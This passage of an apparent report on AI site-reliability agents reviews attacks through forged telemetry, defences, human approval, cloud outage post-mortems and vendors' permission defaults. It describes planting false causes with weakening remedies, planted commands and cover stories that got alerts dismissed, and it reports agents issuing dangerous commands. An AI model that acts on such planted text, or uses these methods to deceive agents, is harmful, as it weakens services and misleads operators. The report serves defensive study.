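In the experiments so far, the telemetry was often noisy or incomplete, but nobody had written it to mislead the agent. On a public service, outsiders can do this because the logs include text they submit. When a customer of the online shop asks for a product that doesn't exist, the error log usually records what the customer typed, because an engineer may need it to find the bug. Failed logins leave user names in the log, and requests for missing pages leave web addresses. An agent that reads the log before deciding what to change may therefore read text written by an attacker. Bilal and colleagues call this a confused-deputy problem, because the attacker has no permission to change the system but can influence an agent that does.

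Forged text can contain embedded instructions or false evidence. An embedded instruction is a command to the model, such as an order to disregard its task, and security researchers call this prompt injection. False evidence describes a cause or circumstance that isn't real, and the agent draws its own conclusion from it. Metrics contain no text, but an outsider can still manipulate them by sending enough bad requests to raise the error rate. The recorded rate is then accurate, even though the service has no fault.

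Bilal and colleagues' threat model treats as untrusted not only log lines that users can influence, but also tickets, chat messages and outside documents. Internal repair instructions and past incident reports are semi-trusted, because they may be outdated or an attacker may have altered them. The tools that change the system need protection from both kinds of text, through checks that the model cannot bypass. An attacker may want to cause a harmful change, steal data or make the agent refuse to work during an incident.

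### A false cause with a remedy attached

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, attacked agents on AIOpsLab's three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. They assumed an outside attacker who knows nothing about the service's internals. Their program explores the public pages and sends requests likely to appear in an error log. The requests contain a short text giving a plausible but false cause for the errors and a remedy that would weaken the system. The errors also set off the alert that starts the agent.

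The harmful remedies were to install software from a source the attacker controls, downgrade a program to a version with known security flaws, or choose a less secure setting. The researchers tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran every combination five times, for 180 runs in total. The agents chose the attacker's remedy in 90% of the runs. Proposing the remedy was enough for a run to count, so the figure measures how often the agents were deceived, not how often a break-in was completed.

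The attack succeeded somewhat less often against the newer model, GPT-4.1 (84%), than against GPT-4o (96%). The hotel service was the hardest target because outsiders could insert text only into its traces, and only as part of a web address, which garbled the text. The attack still worked in 82% of runs on that service.

Embedded instructions were much less effective than false causes. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten well-known forms of prompt injection in the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none of them worked. In about half of these runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. A false cause is harder to spot because it fits the agent's task. The agents on SREGym tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they found, and an attacker can supply one by planting a false cause.

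The applications had no real fault during these tests, so the agents saw little evidence for any explanation but the forged one. During a real incident, an agent would also see evidence of the actual cause. However, an attacker can choose a time when nothing is wrong. When the most resistant setup ran on a schedule, without any alert, it still chose the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

Checking that the service has recovered would not expose the deception either, because the errors stop when the attacker stops sending requests, which makes the harmful remedy appear to have worked.

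### Planted commands and cover stories

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs and error reports in which an attacker had planted a command, usually presented as the documented fix. Each model was given 32 such attacks, five times each, plus ten harmless logs for comparison. The test program intercepted all commands, so none ran.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
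|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column shows how much of the danger exists without an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on forged ones. Some of the harmless logs were reports on resolved incidents that listed the steps already taken, and a model that treats those steps as instructions may repeat them.

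Recognizing an attack did not always stop a model from responding unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 72% of trials and never issued the planted command, but in 19% of trials it issued another command that Shah classed as dangerous. It issued no dangerous commands on harmless logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the suspicious part of a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

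An attacker may also want an agent to overlook something. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company in which a language model decides whether a security alert needs an analyst's attention. The attacker could write to some of the fields the model reads, such as the stated reason for a request. Instructions to mark the activity as harmless changed one verdict by Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, and none by the stronger Gemini 4.

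Canale then had another model write cover stories, for example that the SRE team had authorized the work. This simulated attacker was given only the verdict and could try again. Flash-lite had already dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any forged text. It dismissed 22% of the others after one cover story and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed four of 28 attacks without forged text. It dismissed four of the other 24 (17%) after one cover story, and no more after three further attempts. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. Still, stronger models seem to resist false evidence better, though they are not immune to it.

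### Recognizing forged text and limiting its effect

AIOpsShield, the defence Pasquini and colleagues propose, replaces text that outsiders have put into the telemetry with neutral labels, such as "User 12", before the agent sees it. It doesn't try to judge whether the text is malicious. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors. To find where outsiders' text can appear, a program sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find before the agent goes into service, and records where the marker turns up in the telemetry. A language model then writes a template for each place. Engineers keep access to the original logs.

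None of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place. To test whether it made an agent less effective, the researchers ran one agent on 12 ordinary tasks, three times each. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what customers type. If one customer's unusual input crashed the checkout service, AIOpsShield's label would hide the text that explains the crash.

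AIOpsShield also fails if the setup misses an input or a template doesn't match. New releases can add log messages, so an operator would have to repeat the setup regularly. It doesn't protect against forged tickets or tampered tools, and it leaves metrics as they are, so an attacker can still raise the error rate.

The other defences depend on different things, and some have worked much better than others.

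| Defence | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects injected text | Recognizing malicious wording | Of three detectors tested by Pasquini and colleagues, two missed every attack and the best caught 15%. None of the three that Shah could test caught more than one attack in 32. |
| Telling the agent to report and not carry out fixes | The model's obedience | Seven of Shah's eight models issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama 3.3 70B still did in 30%. |
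| Fixed rules on which alerts a model may dismiss | A risk score calculated without the model | In Canale's simulation, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. |
| Read-only access | Permissions that the model cannot change | A deceived agent can give a wrong diagnosis but cannot change the system. |

Shah's detectors caught the same planted text when it stood alone, but among timestamps and service names it looked like ordinary operational data. Better detectors may catch more of this text, though false evidence doesn't have to contain suspicious wording.

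Fixed rules and read-only access work even if nobody recognizes the attack. In Canale's simulation, only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 missed none of them, though it missed four in three further simulations. Canale also tested the cover-story attacker against the complete system. The attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it tried, but seven attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of a third. In two of the seven, Gemini 4 dismissed the alert that the attacker had tampered with, but another alert that the attacker couldn't influence still revealed the attack.

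How much a limit on an agent's actions helps depends on the remedy the attacker wants it to apply. A list of approved software sources would stop an agent from installing the attacker's program, but not from downgrading to an old version from an approved source, which looks like an ordinary rollback. The agents in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments accepted downgrades more often than any other remedy, in 93% of runs.

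Bilal and colleagues suggest comparing metrics, logs and traces, and giving the agent less authority when they disagree. They warn that the signals can agree and still be wrong. The signals would probably agree in the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, because the failed requests are real and only the explanation is false. It would be more useful to test the explanation itself, for instance by checking whether the blamed software version has the supposed defect.

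### Approval by someone who sees the same evidence

Shah recommends that a person confirm every command that changes the infrastructure. This would stop a deceived agent if the reviewer noticed the deception, but none of these experiments included human reviewers, so they don't show how often a reviewer would notice. Pasquini and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know whether a person has to approve the change, so they designed the harmful remedies to resemble common, valid ones.

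The agents sometimes made the forged explanation more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which was not in the forged text, and added it to its report. A reviewer who checked would find that the version number was correct and that the reported errors had really occurred.

A summary can also leave out what the reviewer needs to see. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini summarize artificial security logs that contained attacks. When the attacker's text imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict, 96% of the summaries accepted that verdict, omitted the attack or played it down. Restricting the model to prepared wording and adding a warning that log fields are untrusted reduced this to 38%. The summaries rarely labelled the activity harmless explicitly, so a program that searched for that label would have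 missed nearly all of the misleading ones.

A reviewer has a much better chance of spotting a forged log entry by reading the original line than by reading only the agent's report. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' examples, a diagnosis and a recommended repair appear where a user name should be, which an engineer who opened the line would probably notice.

The earlier calculation, in which a reviewer blocks nine in ten harmful changes, assumed that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If that held here, an attack that deceives the agent 90% of the time would get past both the agent and the reviewer in 9% of attempts. If the reviewer relies on the agent's report, the rate could be close to 90%. Even 9% is high when the attacker can try again. Eight independent attempts would give a 53% chance of at least one success, although repeated odd proposals might make the reviewer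 suspicious.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Pasquini and colleagues' 90% is a success rate per attempt, under conditions they chose. It doesn't measure how often such attacks happen, which depends on how many attackers try, how many companies let agents read text from users, and what those agents are allowed to change. A company's own systems may also shorten or rewrite log entries before an agent reads them. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes tests of which forged fields survive a real company's log processing and influence the agents that read the processed logs. Its abstract gives no success rates.

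At least one deployed product has had this weakness. The security company Tenable found that outsiders could plant instructions in logs read by Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's tool for explaining cloud logs to its customers. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could potentially have misused the tool's connections to other services or led the user to a fraudulent link. Tenable demonstrated the attack on a mock victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*. SiliconANGLE reported on September 30, 2025 that Google had fixed the flaw.

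Shah also cites a real attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, in which someone planted instructions to delete cloud resources. Those instructions arrived in a tampered code editor extension, not in telemetry.

Neither case documents an actual attack through telemetry on an agent that runs a live service. Such an attack could be hard to recognize afterwards, because the records would contain a burst of failed requests, a plausible diagnosis and a change by an agent with permission to make it.

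## Incident reports on automation that made an outage worse

Operators of large online services often publish reports after serious outages, explaining what failed and what they will change. These reports cover conditions that the experiments could not reproduce: real customers, thousands of connected services and automation that had worked for years. The automation in the outages below followed fixed rules and used no language model.

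### How Amazon's database lost its address

Late on October 19, 2025, DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The outage and its after-effects lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives a detailed timeline in Pacific time.

Before connecting to DynamoDB, a program looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS). Large AWS services such as DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which must change whenever AWS adds capacity or hardware fails, so AWS automated these updates. A program called the DNS Planner monitors DynamoDB's load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers behind each name and their share of the traffic. Another program, the DNS Enactor, applies the plans. Three copies of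 the Enactor run independently in different data center zones, so that the others can continue if one fails.

The failure began when two Enactors worked on the same records at different speeds:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force, and began applying it name by name. It did not repeat the check.
2. Unusual delays forced it to retry several of its updates. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
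3. The second Enactor applied one of the newer plans quickly to all the names, then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for that name disappeared.

The clean-up correctly identified the plan as old, and the first Enactor's check had been correct when it ran. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later gave a more detailed account in a talk, summarized in a write-up titled *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He described a race among three Enactors, triggered by unusual delays in acquiring the locks meant to keep them from interfering with one another. Lorin Hochstein noted on his incident blog, Surfing Complexity (2025), that technology meant to improve reliability had hurt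 AWS here.

The automation could not repair the empty record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state, in which none of the three Enactors could apply a later plan. Engineers traced the outage to DNS after 50 minutes. Some of their internal tools had also stopped working and had to be restored before they could fix the DNS records, which were all back by 2:25 AM.

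Human approval of each change would probably not have prevented this. The records change too often for a person to review every change, and a reviewer who checked the old plan when the first Enactor picked it up would have found it valid. A fixed rule against deleting a plan still in use would have stopped the last step.

### How the recovery caused new failures

DynamoDB was working again at 2:25 AM, but customers still could not start new virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's service for renting them. The program that manages EC2's physical servers holds a lease on each one, a record that expires unless the program renews it every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases expired across the region while the database was down. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones.

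When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the leases on so many servers that requests timed out before it could finish them, and the retries joined the queue. This cycle can continue indefinitely. Suppose the program can grant 1,000 leases a minute, requests expire after five minutes, and 20,000 arrive at once. It grants 5,000 in time. The other 15,000 expire, and their retries line up behind them. If the program works through the expired requests first, it needs another 15 minutes. By then the retries have expired too, so from that point the program is fully busy but grants no leases.

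This was a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies, working cautiously to avoid further damage. At 4:14 AM, almost two hours after DynamoDB recovered, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected management machines, which emptied their queues. All servers had leases again by 5:28 AM.

That recovery overloaded the next system. Every new virtual machine needs a network configuration before it can communicate, and hours of delayed configuration changes arrived at once, so machines started before their network connections were ready. The health checks for Amazon's Network Load Balancer still brought new machines into service. A check could fail because the network was not ready and pass a little later, so the health check system kept removing machines from DNS and putting them back.

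The changing results increased the load on the health-check system, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which takes a load balancer's capacity in an entire zone out of service. Some applications then had too little capacity for their traffic, as in the earlier example of ten servers and a faulty health check. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover, all healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors ended. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

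The failover had a good purpose, which was to keep traffic away from failed zones. But it treated late and failed checks as signs of faulty machines, when the fault was in the network configuration and the checking system. An engineer asked to approve a single removal might have made the same mistake, since the machine was failing its checks.

Automation in other services did damage for similar reasons. Failed health checks triggered the termination of machines used by Lambda, which runs customers' short programs, while EC2 could not reliably supply replacements. Redshift, a service for analyzing large data sets, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. EC2 could not start new machines, so the replacements stalled and left customers' data unavailable. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 AM but did not finish restoring the affected Redshift clusters until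 4:05 AM the next day, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

The automatic safeguards on AWS's support website also had a gap. The site moved to a different region as planned, and it could bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

### What AWS changed

| What failed | AWS's response |
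|---|---|
| DNS automation | Switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it had fixed the race and added protection against incorrect plans |
| Load balancer failover | Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover |
| Server leases | Add tests of the recovery process to the existing tests at large scale |
| Network configuration | Limit incoming work according to the length of the queue |

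The limit on failover is the most relevant to automatic repair in general because it works without anyone knowing whether the health checks are right. If they are wrong, most of the healthy capacity stays in service. The drawback is that the load balancer may keep sending some requests to dead machines when the checks are right about a large failure.

None of the announced changes requires a person to approve each automatic action, and none removes anyone's authority to approve one. AWS stopped the automation it no longer trusted, and it restored the failover the same day, before the new limit was in place.

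The summary is strong evidence for the sequence of events because AWS has the records and describes its own mistakes in detail. It does not include how many outages the DNS automation and failover had previously prevented, so it is not enough to determine whether they did more harm than good.

### Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* asks what will happen when autonomous AI agents amplify a problem in this way. Some of the failures at AWS would be at least as likely with an agent.

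Like the slow Enactor, an agent can act on outdated information. An engineer or another program may change the system while the agent investigates, and waiting for approval makes the information older still. The agent or the reviewer can repeat the decisive check just before making the change, but the system may still change between the check and the action. It is safer for the system receiving the change to reject it automatically if the relevant settings have changed since the agent read them.

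An agent can also depend on what it is supposed to repair. AWS's engineers lost some of their tools in the DNS failure, and Redshift's repair program needed EC2. An SRE agent needs telemetry, a network connection and a working language model. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) describes a failure at its supplier of the Kimi K3 model. At the peak, more than half of the requests from GitHub's Copilot coding assistant to that model failed. An SRE agent that relied on the same supplier could have been unavailable when an operator needed it.

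The failover's mishandling of health checks may apply less directly to agents. A fixed rule removes a machine when a check fails, while an agent could look up why the check failed, notice the backlog of network changes and leave the machine alone. But the agent would have to look past the first plausible explanation, and the agents tested on SREGym often did not. AWS's lease failure would also have been hard for an agent, because no written procedure existed and those agents did worst on unfamiliar failures.

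Two other differences make agents harder to control than the Enactor. Once AWS understood the race condition, its programmers could reproduce it, correct the code and test the correction. An agent may respond differently to the same situation, so fixing one bad decision gives less assurance about others. The Enactor could also only change DNS records, although that was enough to disable much of a region. After switching off an agent that writes its own scripts, engineers would still have to find and undo whatever it had changed.

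### GitHub's 43-second disconnection

In October 2018, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lost the connection between its main East Coast data center and its network hub for 43 seconds because of maintenance on optical equipment. The resulting disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

GitHub's databases each have a primary copy that accepts changes and other copies that follow it. When a primary becomes unreachable, a program called Orchestrator promotes another copy to replace it. Orchestrator runs in several locations, and a majority of its instances must agree before a failover, so one instance with a bad connection cannot trigger one alone. During the 43-second disconnection, the instances on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud had in fact lost contact with the main data center. They formed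 a majority and moved the primaries to the West Coast.

When the connection returned, each coast had changes that the other lacked. The East Coast databases had only a few seconds of them, 954 in one of the busiest clusters. But GitHub's applications immediately began sending new changes to the West Coast, and more than half an hour of these had accumulated by the time engineers settled on a plan. Moving the primaries straight back would have put users' data at risk, but leaving them in place made the site unusable for many people, because East Coast applications now had to cross the country for most database calls.

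GitHub chose to protect the data. Engineers restored multi-terabyte databases from backups, waited for the copies to catch up, and then returned the primaries to the East Coast. GitHub lost no user data, but it had to reconcile the few seconds of unmatched changes by hand.

Orchestrator ran as configured, but nobody had made sure that the applications could work with the result. GitHub's main fix was to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases across regions.

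Requiring human approval would probably have prevented this failover, but only because of the delay. GitHub's monitoring sent its first alerts two minutes after the disconnection, when the link was already back. A program that waited one minute before acting would have worked just as well. If the data center had really been lost, either delay would have prolonged the outage. Alarms that wait for a fault to persist involve the same trade-off.

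The case also shows that an action can become irreversible while people are still investigating it. Returning the primaries would have been much easier in the first seconds than after half an hour of new data. A company that relies on undoing an agent's mistakes needs to know how long each kind of change stays easy to undo.

### An autoscaler that watched the wrong program

On August 17, 2026, GitHub had an outage of more than seven and a half hours because automation failed to act. GitHub's services run alongside a helper program, called a sidecar, that handles their network connections. As traffic reached a new peak, a sidecar hit its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaler, which adds capacity, monitored the service but not the sidecar's limits, so it didn't scale up correctly.

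Requests backed up until four load-balancing machines reached their own limits and logins began to fail across the site. Two separate kinds of retries then added to the load, as Hochstein points out in Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026). GitHub's own gateways retried requests to the overloaded load balancers, while a bug in the code editor Visual Studio Code made it send repeated login requests for Copilot. Traffic to the service that handles those requests rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000.

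Engineers could not fix the copies of Visual Studio Code on customers' computers during the outage. They moved traffic to another region, stopped the load-balancing program on the four saturated machines, reduced the gateways' retries and blocked the Copilot login requests. As with AWS's leases, engineers had to turn away work to end the overload. They then let the blocked traffic back in gradually.

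GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), by the company's chief technology officer, reports that no code or configuration change caused the outage. The faulty scaling policy was already in place and did no visible harm until traffic grew. Monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) had doubled since April to 2.9 billion. An agent that started by looking for a recent release, often a sensible first step, would not have found the cause there.

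GitHub's fixes include stricter limits on retries and an autoscaling policy that accounts for sidecars. Hochstein objects that companies put too much effort into preventing the last incident and too little into handling new ones. He also regrets that GitHub published almost nothing about how its engineers found the cause. Updates on the public status page alternated between saying the problem had been identified and reporting further trouble, which suggests that the engineers may have settled on an incomplete explanation more than once. Without an account of their diagnosis, outsiders can't compare it with what an agent might have done.

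Nine days later, GitHub had an outage in which more automation might have helped. A burst of events overloaded a database, and the company had no automatic circuit breaker, a program that cuts incoming work at the first signs of overload. Engineers limited the work by hand, and GitHub reports that their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database fully. The company now plans to automate this step.

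### How often people have to intervene

The VOID (Verica Open Incident Database) contains more than 10,000 public reports on software incidents. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm". She found 459 reports and narrowed them to 189 for closer study.

Nash labeled each incident by whether automation detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or formed part of the solution, and it often played more than one role. She also recorded whether the company planned further automation afterwards and whether people had to intervene to resolve the incident, which they did in 75% of the incidents involving automation. A press release from The VOID (2024) lists ways automation made matters worse, including retry storms, unexpected interactions between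 components and interference with access to logs.

The same press release describes the 75% differently, as the share of cases in which people have to step in when automation does not work as intended. This would exclude incidents in which the automation worked, while Nash's wording covers all incidents that involved automation, including those where it only raised the alert.

The 75% figure also lacks a comparison. Without automation, people have to resolve nearly every incident that does not end on its own, so 75% could mean that automation reduced their work. Restoring a service after automation has failed is also a different task from approving its actions beforehand. Engineers were essential to the AWS recovery, but there is little reason to think they would have rejected the old DNS plan.

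Nash argues more broadly, in Google's podcast interview *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, that more AI will require more human experts. Her example is a talk on metastable failures whose speaker said his team had "stumbled upon" the solutions. When she asked how, she was told that some very capable people had worked them out. This is a reasonable argument for keeping such people available, but the 189 reports can't be used to test it for AI agents, which were only beginning to be used in operations when she did the study.

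### Why successful repairs are missing from the reports

A successful automatic repair rarely leads to a public report. If Kubernetes restarts a crashed program and customers notice nothing, the company has nothing to explain. The imaginary company below shows how much this can affect the count.

| Outcome | Failures | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Automation repaired the failure | 9,900 | 10 |
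| People had to intervene | 100 | 30 |

People intervened in 30 of the 40 published cases, or 75%, but in only 1% of all the failures. A company whose automation usually fails could have the same 75% rate in its published cases. Nash's figure therefore doesn't measure how often automation fails, and a company can't use it to estimate how often its own automatic repairs will need help.

Several factors affect which incidents become public. Companies usually write a detailed report only when an incident warrants the effort, such as a widespread outage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)*. Even a short notice on a status page usually needs an employee's approval, and *Empirical Characterization of User Reports about Cloud Failures* (2021) warns that employees may have reasons to withhold it, including the risk of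 a bad performance review. The trade publication InfoQ notes that near misses are also scarce in the VOID.

Nash's search terms also skew the sample toward failures. Searching for "retry storm" finds incidents in which automated retries made an overload worse, and there is no equally common term for retries that worked.

The reports that do appear vary greatly in detail. In an overview of the VOID, Nash (2022) lists social media posts, status pages and news articles alongside full investigations. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, Aldea (2025) examined the VOID's reports from 2022 to 2024 and discarded most of them as too short. A typical discarded report contained little more than a statement that a service had a problem and the company had resolved it.

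Aldea had a language model label the remaining 348 reports. Its labels were more than 80% accurate on a sample of 34 that she had checked by hand. After she removed planned maintenance, the model marked manual recovery as necessary in 26% of the incidents caused by a software change and 11% of the others, or 19% overall. This is compatible with Nash's 75%, because Aldea included incidents without any automation and a short report may not mention what engineers did. The difference shows how much the result depends on which reports are included and what counts as intervention.

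Companies' internal records are more complete. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of the company's incident reviews from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31%, and hardware 2%. But these categories cover only what triggered an outage, not whether an automated response then made it worse.

Mistaken automatic actions can also go unreported. If a program restarts a healthy server and other servers handle its traffic, customers see no outage and engineers may never look into it. Public reports leave out both the repairs that worked and the mistakes that did little damage, so nobody can tell from them which is more common.

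## AI agents in production: permissions, reported results and accidents

Microsoft, AWS and the monitoring company Datadog sell SRE agents that can change live systems, and each has its own rules for when the agent must wait for a person. The default settings matter because they apply unless a customer changes them.

### What the agents may do by default

Azure SRE Agent, which looks after services in Microsoft's cloud, has two main modes. In review mode, it investigates, proposes a change and waits for an administrator to click Approve or Deny. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, new agents start in review mode. But each response plan, which tells the agent how to handle one type of incident, has its own setting that overrides the agent's. New response plans and new scheduled tasks start in autonomous mode.

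An operator who writes a response plan for production incidents and keeps the default setting therefore gets an agent that can act without approval, even though Microsoft recommends review mode for these incidents. Microsoft's product update *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* says that by default the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval. That is true of the agent's general default but not of the default for new response plans, so operators have to check the setting in every plan.

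Even in review mode, the agent needs approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. It can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval unless the operator adds further checks.

Permissions are a separate control from the agent's mode. Microsoft lets the agent run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its account has permission to run. If the account lacks permission, the agent prompts an administrator to authorize that one operation with their own credentials, even in autonomous mode. An operator who wants quick investigations without unsupervised changes can therefore give the agent read-only access in any mode.

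AWS has been more restrictive. Its DevOps Agent could only read from customers' cloud accounts until August 25, 2026, when AWS added "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. According to AWS's *What's new*, read-only actions are on by default and actions that create or modify resources are off. When the agent proposes a change, it pauses until someone approves or rejects the change, according to AWS's *ApprovalAction*.

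Takayama (2026) tested the new feature in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* and explains how its limits work together. The customer first gives the agent a role, which is a set of permissions it can borrow. AWS's ready-made role excludes little besides nine services that manage accounts, identities and credentials. But the agent never gets all of these permissions at once. After each approval, it receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources, and the operation must also be on a list that AWS maintains.

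The agent refuses some operations even if the role allows and a person approves them. It won't delete servers, databases or other resources, because AWS wants operators to do that themselves with their own credentials. It also won't change the boundaries on its own permissions, or start a program with a role attached, since that program could then do things the agent can't.

Takayama tried two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, someone had removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent planned to restore the rule, which would have helped, but the necessary operation was not on AWS's list of allowed operations, so a person had to make the repair. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered.

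MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that AWS released a successor, AWS Ops Agent, in December 2026. AWS's *Document history* lists new instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway, and rolling back its changes.

Datadog's agent, Bits AI, offers three ways to change infrastructure. The engineer can copy and run a suggested command, click to approve it, or let the agent act alone. Datadog's *Bits Remediation* explains that the agent can run a change only if a rule called a guardrail covers both the action and its target. It acts without approval only if that guardrail is an "Allow" rule, an option still in preview. In Datadog's example, the agent may adjust a checkout service's memory limits in the test environment by itself but needs approval to make the same change elsewhere.

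Once a customer has connected the coding tool, Bits AI drafts a fix whenever it traces a failure to the code. By default, a person has to open the pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect). An operator can let the agent open pull requests itself, but someone still has to review and merge them.

Cognition, the maker of Devin, also uses pull requests. *Introducing Auto-Triage* (2026) describes how Devin monitors incoming alerts, investigates them and returns its findings with suggested next steps, sometimes including a pull request. Devin Oncall carried out repairs itself when it got its perfect score on SREGym-Lite, but that was on a test system, where mistakes do no harm.

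| Product | What it can do without approval by default | What needs approval | Can an operator remove the approval step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Read; make changes under new response plans and scheduled tasks, within its permissions | Infrastructure changes in review mode | Yes |
| AWS DevOps Agent, as of August 2026 | Read | Every change, once the customer has switched changes on | No |
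| Datadog Bits AI | Investigate; draft code fixes if the coding tool is connected | Infrastructure changes that a guardrail covers | Yes, in preview |

### How much a trial period can prove

Microsoft advises operators to start in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of action they consistently approve. Operators will learn less in that time about kinds of action that rarely come up.

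If the agent proposes a certain restart three times a day, the operator sees 84 of them in four weeks. If all 84 are harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence. For an action proposed twice a week, the operator sees eight, and if all eight are harmless, the rate could still be as high as 31%. Many responses to serious failures are probably this rare.

These figures also apply to later months only if those months resemble the trial. A restart that is safe in four quiet weeks can overload the remaining servers during a holiday sale, as in the ten-server example. A record of approvals shows only that the reviewer agreed with the agent, so the operator has to check what happened after each change to learn whether it was right.

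### Results that concern advice

Most published company results concern diagnosis, with people still making the repair. Meta described a tool in 2024 that searches for the code change behind a failure. Simple rules cut thousands of recent changes to a few hundred, and a language model then picked the five most likely. In a test on past investigations involving Meta's main web code, the right change was among the five in 42% of cases. Microsoft researchers reported the same year that their system RCACopilot picked the right category of root cause in about 77% of cases drawn from a year of incidents in the company's email delivery service.

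The 42% and 77% figures both have a clear denominator, which makes them more useful than most, but the tasks differ too much for them to be compared with each other. They are also old, and come from models much weaker than those of late 2026. A list of five candidates is fine for an engineer who can check them all, but an agent that rolled back all five would undo at least four changes that hadn't caused the failure.

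Newer reports tend to measure effort. *AI Agent Incident Response* (Hingel, 2026) reports that Augment Code, which sells coding agents, cut the human effort in its own on-call investigations by about 81%. This figure measures working time, not the share of incidents diagnosed correctly. For a team that spends an hour investigating each of 100 incidents a month, an 81% reduction would save 81 hours. If the agent misled the team in five of those incidents and each outage lasted two hours longer as a result, the engineers would still save most of their time, but customers would have ten more hours of outages.

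Customers' praise on vendors' own sites is even harder to use. On an AWS page, United Airlines says the DevOps Agent investigates problems and provides precise steps to resolve them. The airline's figures, such as more than 500 AWS accounts and 20,000 small programs, describe the size of its systems, not how often the agent was right. On Datadog's *Bits AI SRE* page, customers credit the agent with reducing noise and identifying false leads.

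Some agents don't change the system but decide whether a failure needs an engineer's immediate attention. Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder for failures in the system that tests and releases its code. *Claude on call* describes how Claude reads every relevant alert, compares it with written criteria and decides whether to page an engineer or let the matter wait until morning. Claude can do harm without write access, because if it wrongly decides that an alert can wait, no engineer is woken to deal with the failure.

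In the page's example of such a criterion, Claude pages the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a known release window, and otherwise makes a note. This rule prevents needless pages during planned releases, but it also means Claude would not wake the engineer if a release broke something. The time conditions that Tencent's engineers mostly rejected carry the same risk.

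### Results that concern changes

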